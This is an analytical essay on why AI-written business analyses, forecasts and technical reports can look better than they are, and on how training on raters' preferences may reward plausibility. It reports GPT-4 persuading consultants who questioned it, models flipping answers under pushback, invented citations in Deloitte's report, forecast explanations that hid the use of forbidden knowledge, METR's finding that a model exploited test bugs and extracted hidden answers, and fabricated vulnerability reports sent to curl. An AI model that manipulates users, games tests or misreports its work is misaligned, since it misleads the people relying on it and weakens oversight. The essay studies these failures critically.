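The best-known experiment on AI and business analysis is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders at a fictional company, and asked which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed complete but pointed to the wrong brand, and the consultants could see why only by reading the interviews carefully. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

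One group worked without AI, a second could use GPT-4, and a third also received an overview of how to use it. Other BCG consultants and business students then rated the recommendations from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without knowing which brand was correct. In the table, the ratings for the AI groups are the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of AI.

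| Group | Correct brand | Rating, all answers | Rating, wrong answers | Rating, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Consultants who used GPT-4 were right less often than those who worked without AI, but readers rated their recommendations more highly. Even their wrong answers scored higher than the correct answers of consultants without AI. The figures for wrong answers are imprecise because only 105 people chose the wrong brand, but the pattern is the same in both AI groups.

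The graders made no mistake, since the researchers had asked them about presentation and argument. But if a developer used such ratings as a reward, training could favour answers that sound right over answers that rest on evidence.

The 2023 experiment can't show how often AI misleads analysts, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail. On 18 other business tasks, from inventing shoes to writing outlines, GPT-4 raised the quality of the consultants' work by more than 30%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the experiment, concludes that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its users can't tell where it fails.

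GPT-4 is also several generations old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, points out that the models of early 2023 had no reasoning mode. A current model might well find the clue in the interviews, though readers may still rate a well-written wrong answer as highly as before.

### When the consultants pushed back

Some of the consultants did question GPT-4's advice. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, including Dell'Acqua, studied 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts from a similar case about clothing brands. When consultants asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their questions and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. When they questioned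 it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to a partnership in which "we" were solving the problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users.

In the *Harvard Business Review*, Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. That figure and the figure of 72 could both be correct if 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, which would mean most never did.

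Downes (2026), a researcher on online learning, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because more than four in five consultants without AI reached the intended answer in the earlier experiment. However, people trained at the same firm may share assumptions.

A more serious difficulty is that defending an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong. A model that dropped a correct recommendation as soon as someone questioned it would be no more useful. To separate stubbornness from good judgement, researchers would need to challenge right and wrong answers in the same way and see whether the model responds differently.

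*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) made a comparison of this kind with other tasks, and the models it tested often changed their answers under challenge. Llama 3.3 70B did so 93.9% of the time when the user simply asked whether it was sure. GPT-4o mini did so about 25% of the time, but a casually assertive objection raised this to 71%. After that objection, it abandoned 79% of its wrong answers and 61% of its correct ones, so whether it changed an answer depended only partly on whether the answer was right.

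Users did different things in these tests and in the study of consultants, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, and it supplied justifications. In the later tests, users said or implied that the answer was wrong, and the models often agreed. In both cases, the model gave a reply that fitted the user's last message, without necessarily rechecking the evidence. Raters might reward both kinds of reply, but neither study traced the behaviour to a stage of training.

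Asking the chatbot whether $412 million is right therefore gives the reader of a market report little evidence either way. Randazzo's group recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a second model as a critic. The second model would need access to the trade report.

### Deloitte's refund

Australia has a well-documented case of unsupported citations in paid professional work. In December 2024, its Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that applies its rules for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. In August, a journalist passed on an academic's complaint about the report's references, and the department later released its correspondence with the firm.

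The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with page numbers. She confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about modular system design. According to the complaint, Carney's article instead argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025), writing in Fortune, reported that the document also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

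Deloitte told Australia's finance department that Deloitte staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, which had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI tools only for analysing computer code. The department asked for the last instalment back, and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

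Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since much of the review concerned software. But if the findings never depended on the legal sources, citing them made the report look better supported than it was. Otherwise, Deloitte needed to reconsider its argument as well as correct the references.

The case is weak evidence about preference-based training. The released letters don't name the model that completed the citations, and pretraining alone could explain the errors, since a citation is another familiar form that a model can fill in whether or not the book exists.

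The Deloitte case is better evidence about checking, although convincing references may have misled a careful reviewer, or nobody may have looked. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which suggests that nobody looked. The academic who noticed the problem worked in the same field and could recognise that a colleague had never written the book.

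## Forecasts

Readers cannot check a forecast when a model writes it, so they have to judge whether the future it describes seems believable. Detail helps to persuade them, although each extra detail makes the forecast less likely to come true.

### Why the better story is the worse bet

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found this effect among professional forecasters. At a conference in July 1982, they asked 115 analysts about the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension.

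The invasion gives readers a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. About 85% of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

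Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists objected that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible" in such questions, in which case they aren't making a logical error. This objection matters much less for training a chat model than for judging human reasoning, because a rater who picks the more plausible of two forecasts can reward the less probable one however the rater interprets "probable".

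Suppose a model forecasts that sales of compostable fishing nets will pass $100 million by 2030, and explains how. The European Union will require such nets in some fisheries (probability 0.7). If it does, a large manufacturer will open a factory (0.6). If both happen, prices will fall far enough for sales to pass $100 million (0.5). Every step is at least as likely as not, but the probability of the whole story is

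0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

A reader who goes by the average step, 0.6, will overestimate it almost threefold.

Sales could also pass $100 million in some other way. If there is a 10% chance of that when the story fails, the total probability is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.10, or about 29%. A story can reasonably raise a reader's estimate of the outcome by pointing out a route the reader had overlooked, but it can't make the outcome by that route more probable than the outcome overall.

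### Scoring a forecast after the event

If a forecaster states a probability p, we can score it once we know what happened. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

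For the story with a probability of 0.21, the expected score is 0.166 for a forecast of 21% and 0.318 for a forecast of 60%. The proof also works if q is only the forecaster's belief, even a mistaken one. Stating that belief gives the best score the forecaster can expect, so the rule rewards honesty.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. The story comes true 21% of the time, and whenever it does, the exaggerated forecast of 60% gets the better score. A low average score can also mislead. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475 on average without knowing anything about the individual cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares models with each other and with the base rate, which is how often such events happen.

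A rater who scores a forecast on the day it is written does not yet know the outcome, y, and so cannot use the formula. If the rater instead gives a better score the closer the forecast, p, is to their own estimate, g, the model does best by stating g, whatever the true probability is. If the model also explains its forecast, it can raise its reward without knowing anything about the future by writing a persuasive explanation that moves g towards p.

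### Following the trend in stock returns

Researchers can collect many forecasts of share prices and score them later. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* They gave the model only numbers, without company names, whereas the chatbots that recommended Spanish shares could draw on information about each company.

The researchers took 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weeks of returns and asked it to rank the same stocks. It mostly expected recent winners to keep winning. The latest week's return influenced its ranking more than ten times as strongly as the return from the week before, compared with about three times for the human participants. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, so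 the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do worse. Its average stated confidence was 0.73, and adjusting the forecasts for that confidence didn't make them more accurate.

Returns sometimes do follow trends, so the researchers also simulated monthly market returns with different patterns. At one extreme, a good month was usually followed by another good month, and at the other, by a bad one. GPT-4o put nearly the same weight on the latest month in both cases (6.6 and 5.9 in the researchers' regressions), so it expected trends to continue even when returns usually reversed.

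In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for individual stocks and asked for next month's return, with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the past returns in the prompt averaged 1.38% and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. The gap between forecast and outcome wasn't statistically significant in this sample of 485. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, it gave 4.11% on average, a rate that would increase an investment more than 120-fold over that period.

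GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow and contained the actual return only 69.3% of the time. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns would have contained it 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts were high on average, but the returns it missed were mostly large gains, because its ranges allowed too little for very good months. It still did much better than the chief financial officers in an earlier survey, whose 80% ranges for the whole market contained the result 36% of the time.

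Better prompts helped a little. In forecasts for the whole market, the weight on the latest month fell from 9.17 with the ordinary prompt to 7.61 when the researchers told GPT-4o to apply a suitable model. When they included a summary of research on this exact mistake, the weight was 6.21, about a third lower than with the ordinary prompt. General advice to avoid human biases had little effect. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, notes that the models make these mistakes despite "knowing" the relevant research.

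GPT-4o's explanations mostly pointed to recent gains, upward momentum and investor confidence. Market commentators often write this way, so a reader would probably find nothing wrong with the explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned the habit from human text. They didn't compare models before and after preference-based training, so it is unclear whether raters strengthened the habit.

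The researchers repeated the whole-market test with OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found similar trend-following. All four models are at least a generation old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

### Confidence that doesn't reach the page

GPT-4o's stated confidence did not help in those rankings, but the model may contain better information about its own reliability than its stated confidence provides. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, looked for this information in the probabilities the model uses to pick each token. They showed GPT-4o 100,000 news items about companies and asked whether each was positive or negative for the share price. Because only two answers were possible, they could use the probability of the chosen one as a measure of "inner confidence".

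The researchers compared the answers with how each share moved that day. Among the fifth of answers with the highest inner confidence, 64.7% were right. Among the fifth with the lowest, about 51% were right, hardly better than chance.

They then simulated trading on overnight news by buying shares in companies with good news and betting against those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary.

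| Predictions used | Excess return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 50% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −10% (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.39 |

Selecting the predictions with high stated confidence didn't raise the return and gave a worse Sharpe ratio than using all of them. The two kinds of confidence are related, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but stated confidence also depends on which answer the model has just written. When the researchers repeated the same prompt for the same news item, GPT-4o sometimes answered "positive" and sometimes "negative", and its stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average when it answered "positive".

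Two forecasts can therefore read alike even when only one deserves any trust, because the information that distinguishes them is lost when the model turns its probabilities into text. Developers could show users the probabilities, but these are often too extreme to be taken literally. The researchers use them only to rank predictions.

The trading returns also call for some caution. They came mainly from betting against shares, and were particularly strong for small companies with rarely traded shares, which can be expensive to trade in practice.

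### When the model already knows the result

Researchers often test a forecasting method on the past, because they would otherwise have to wait for results. They might ask a model to forecast the next year's inflation as if it were August 2008. But a model trained in 2025 will have learned about the financial crisis. If it predicts falling inflation, it may be recalling what happened, in which case its accuracy doesn't show how well it would forecast 2027. This problem is called look-ahead bias. Alexander Denev, whose firm forecasts inflation, says in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* that language models "don't have a point-in-time notion".

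The usual remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, use two prompts to check whether this works. Both prompts give the model economic figures from May 2005 and tell it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The first gives today's date as 15 May 2005, and the second gives it as 15 February 2030. A model that obeys should make the same forecasts in both cases, because it may use only the figures and what it knew up to May 2002.

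The researchers, economists at the Bank of Russia, did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. For each date, they collected 100 real and fake forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and economic growth. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 each failed on all three measures. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

The models' explanations often concealed the problem. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, inflation of 3.7% and growth of 0.8%. Under the real date, DeepSeek-V3.1 usually treated them as signs of a recession, and its explanation was that such a low interest rate showed that weak growth was a bigger danger than inflation. Given the same figures under the fake date, it treated inflation as the bigger danger. The first explanation sounds like ordinary economic reasoning, so someone who read only that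 one would have had little reason to suspect that the model was using information it had been instructed to ignore. The problem was easier to see in Qwen3 Instruct, where a forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

Failing the test doesn't prove look-ahead bias. A model might respond to the year 2030 itself, or treat the forecast date as the real limit on what it may use. To check the first possibility, Eliseev and Seleznev varied future dates with a cutoff close to the models' release. The forecasts usually changed much less, though Qwen3 Instruct showed some sensitivity to the time of year. To check the second, they made the cutoff and the forecast date the same, and the models failed again. But a model could also fail this version because it has far more background information about 2008 than it will have about a month that follows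 its release.

Look-ahead bias doesn't explain every result from past data. GPT-4o followed trends as strongly in stock contests from after its training data ended as in earlier ones. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza found that its internal confidence was higher when it correctly recalled past returns, but was no higher for news from before that date than for later news. News about thousands of companies is probably harder for a model to remember than a global crisis.

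Web search can also leak answers when a system is tested on old questions, because a page found today may reveal what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on such questions, slightly better than the 0.111 of expert forecasters (lower is better). Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of search results. The system led by only 0.003, so even a few leaked answers could have affected the comparison.

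### Models against expert forecasters

The best tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Language models have improved quickly on these tests, and the best now forecast about as well as human experts.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's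 system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

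Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the current market price with each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. As of 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecast that restates the market price may be accurate, but that accuracy comes from the price, not from any reasons the model adds.

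The forecasting site Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, which avoids relying on the old human baseline. The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
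| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) published the latest result, a near tie (p = 0.935), on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The best bots also did much better than the rest, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

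Most of the leaders are specialised systems that search for news, run several models and combine their forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general chat models are only about six months behind them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandons his view of a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with one of the companies that build such systems.

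These results show that a language model's forecasts can be more than plausible. The wording of the prompt may also matter. Metaculus prompts its own bots to state the outcome if nothing changes and to describe one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". It also reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Asking for both scenarios should work against the conjunction effect, because the model can't base its forecast on only one story. However, Metaculus hasn't isolated the effect of these instructions, and its bots fell out of the top ten in spring 2026.

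Business forecasts are often conditional, which makes them harder. A company may want to know how large the market will be if the European Union requires compostable nets. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. He also says that both people and models forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. He points to a long run of underestimates, which is stronger evidence than one surprise, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

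### Training on what happened

Developers can also score a forecast once the outcome is known. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turned news from July 2024 to January 2026 into 8,041 yes-or-no questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B only information from before a cutoff date, and the model reasoned about each question and gave a probability. They trained it on 7,076 of the questions and kept 965 for testing.

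The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward came from a scoring rule that compared each answer with the actual outcome, and no rater judged the reasoning.

The researchers compared five scoring rules, and under each one a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the true probability. The table shows three of them. The logarithmic rule penalises confident errors most severely, and the Beta(8,8) rule reacts mainly to changes near 50%. The last column gives the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

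| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ranking of two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

In the test questions, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecaster who said 28.5% every time would get a Brier score of 0.204 (0.285 × 0.715). The starting model improved on this by about 9%, and the Brier-trained model by about 19%. The Brier-trained model was only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so much of its gain seems to have come from giving probabilities that better matched how often events happened. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model. This is the correction we would want if the starting model had been assigning too much probability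 to plausible stories, but the experiment doesn't show why its forecasts were too high.

The choice of rule mattered, even though all five reward the truth in theory. The model trained with Beta(8,8) forecast worst of the five and wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,692 tokens against 1,089 for the Brier-trained model. Longer reasoning didn't go with better forecasts here, though it looks more careful to a reader. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences may be chance. The lead authors also work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software was used to generate the questions.

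Training on outcomes therefore removes part of the problem. It rewards the model for stating the right probability, but the explanation can still contain an invented statistic without penalty, as long as the probability is good. If the developer then trains the model's prose on raters' preferences, that training can again favour explanations that tell a good story.

It also depends on events that resolve soon and clearly, and Turtel and colleagues left out questions with ambiguous outcomes. For the fishing-net market, a developer could ask the model whether the European Union will publish a draft rule within 90 days, and score the answer when that period ends. A forecast of the market's size in 2030 would produce no reward for years.

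## Technical assessments

Some technical claims take much more work to check than others. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, no matter how odd the proof looks to a reader. A claim that a new database design will handle ten times the traffic may go untested until traffic grows that much.

The cost of checking should affect what training rewards. Suppose raters compare a sound technical answer with a flawed one that looks better. A rater who checks always picks the sound answer, and a rater who doesn't check picks it 30% of the time. If raters check a share c of the comparisons, the sound answer wins

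c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.7c

of them. That is 93% if raters check nine comparisons in ten, but only 37% if they check one in ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap goes from about 2.6 points in favour of the sound answer to 0.5 points against it. With these numbers, training starts to favour the flawed answer when raters check fewer than about 29% of the comparisons.

| Technical claim | What a check involves | Rough effort |
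|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Running a proof checker | Mostly computer time |
| Program with tests | Running the tests, then reading the code for what they miss | Minutes to hours |
| Security report | Reproducing the fault and deciding whether an attacker could use it | Hours to days |
| Research result | Review by an expert on that exact question | Days |
| Research idea | Carrying it out | About 100 hours |
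| Design review | Building the system and using it | Months or years |

AI systems now do extremely well on problems whose answers are easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Because Lean checks the proof, readers only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, whether or not they find the model's prose convincing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the validation of scientific ideas in general as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and funders.

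### Code that passes its tests

Tests make a program easier to check, but only for what they cover. A function that sorts customers by surname might pass every test because all the test names are English, then put "Ångström" in the wrong place. It might also duplicate a function the project already has. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, would then have good reason not to merge it into the official version.

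Models can also pass tests without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, though it notes that prompts can affect the rate.

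A program scored these tasks, so the cheating didn't succeed by pleasing a rater. Training that rewards passing tests is a more obvious possible cause than preference-based training, though METR's result doesn't identify the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded small models for passing two easy tests, the models wrote faulty programs that were hard to read.

Software maintainers see a milder version of the problem. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, free software for transferring data over the internet, which has many billions of installations. In *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), he reported a steep rise in proposed changes made at least partly with AI. He doesn't mind this if the changes are good, but their quality varied, and many contributors pasted in long AI-generated explanations. He suspects that some didn't understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor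 to two open proposals at a time.

In a separate study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that had passed their tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them. This shows that passing tests is a poor guide to whether code is good enough to use, but not which stage of training is responsible. Stenberg's account is also evidence of a gap between appearance and substance, but because people chose to submit the changes it describes, it is weak evidence of how the models were trained.

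### Security reports to curl

To check a security report, maintainers have to understand it, reproduce the fault and decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report in slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

Early AI-written reports often described faults that didn't exist. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) classes about 20% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 as "AI slop". By early July, only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. One report in his slides blamed a function that curl doesn't have and included an invented debugging session, crash and memory contents as evidence. The slides describe such reports as confident and overly polite, with "zero substance".

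AI-powered tools also found real vulnerabilities in the same period. In one week of December 2025, two of the six reports were clearly slop, but *Daniel's week*, December 13, 2025 notes that such tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Rejecting every report that sounded like AI would have left users exposed to real vulnerabilities.

curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities. It ended the payments on 1 February 2026 because of the junk, as Stenberg recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When the project returned to its old reporting platform in March, the reports were much better. The share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, could write that invented reports had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the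 hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Engineers at the company Aisle, using AI tools over about a year, found 35 vulnerabilities that curl has published, more than any other group or individual, as Stenberg reports in *A curl audit by Aisle*.

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security faults, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

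Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified the kind of problem they claimed. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because the maintainers had begun applying a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability.

This pattern fits the effort that checking takes. AI-written reports now often include a reproducer, a short program or set of commands that triggers the fault. Anyone can run it to see whether the fault exists, so invented crashes are now caught early. A reproducer doesn't show how serious the fault is, which depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could realistically do. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at judging this, but adds that human reporters are too.

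Better reports have increased the total amount of checking, because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was getting more than one report a day in May, four to five times the rate of 2024. For a stretch in October, it got about ten a day. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the maintainers were so overloaded that they decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, where other people can help assess them.

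None of this separates the effect of preference-based training from other causes. People hoping for a payment had a reason to submit anything that might look credible, and pretraining alone can produce a plausible name for a function that doesn't exist. Invented reports have also nearly disappeared while developers still use preference-based training, which counts against any claim that such training must keep producing them.

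The length of the reports is more likely to be an effect of training. They run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, which annoys the maintainers who have to read them. Raters have often preferred longer answers, so training could have encouraged a habit that specialists dislike. But nobody has compared reports from the same model before and after preference-based training, and some of the length may come from users who ask for detail to make a report look thorough.

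### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A proposed experiment can sound excellent because no one has yet run into its problems. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such proposals work in practice. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the new study, researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, 24 from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. All concerned language models and were meant to be feasible within three months.

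Si and colleagues asked participants for their preferred topics, then randomly assigned each of them an idea without revealing whether it came from a person or a model. Participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

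| Quality rated | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. For effectiveness, the "before" score is the reviewers' guess about whether the method would work, and the "after" score is their judgement of the results. The AI ideas' fall of almost 1.9 points on this measure is therefore the clearest sign that they had looked better than they were.

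The human ideas' final scores were higher on every measure, but the evidence for this difference is weak. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was statistically significant. Four of the five main differences were significant when they counted every review separately, but several reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about whether AI ideas are worse.

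The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see, for example, that one method barely improved on a simple instruction to be empathetic. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

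Some AI ideas also called for work that was too expensive to do. One proposed having native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. When the researchers left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

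Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before the experiments was mostly a poor guide to its score afterwards. For AI ideas, excitement scores before and after were moderately negatively correlated. A developer who trained a model on experts' ratings of untested proposals could therefore reward ideas that sound exciting and don't work. However, the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings or compare versions of Claude from different training stages. The ideas they studied were also limited to prompting techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old.

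### When agents do the research themselves

AI agents can now run experiments as well as propose them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two then-unpublished papers by human researchers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the result as a conference submission.

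The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with only occasional human help on logistics. But both reviewers rejected the work, giving it scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methods "bizarre" and thought such results came from choices made after seeing the data. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

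A calculation shows why Nguyen's objection matters. Suppose a method has an even chance of working, and a small experiment would detect a working method only 30% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the method works is still

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42.

The agents treated weak negative results like this as findings. They also abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their credits unspent.

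These papers were not simply overconfident. Africa called the writing so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the agent had done. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them.

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered decisive, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but did not improve the evidence. Hedges can therefore become a surface feature too, if a writer adds them instead of running a better experiment.

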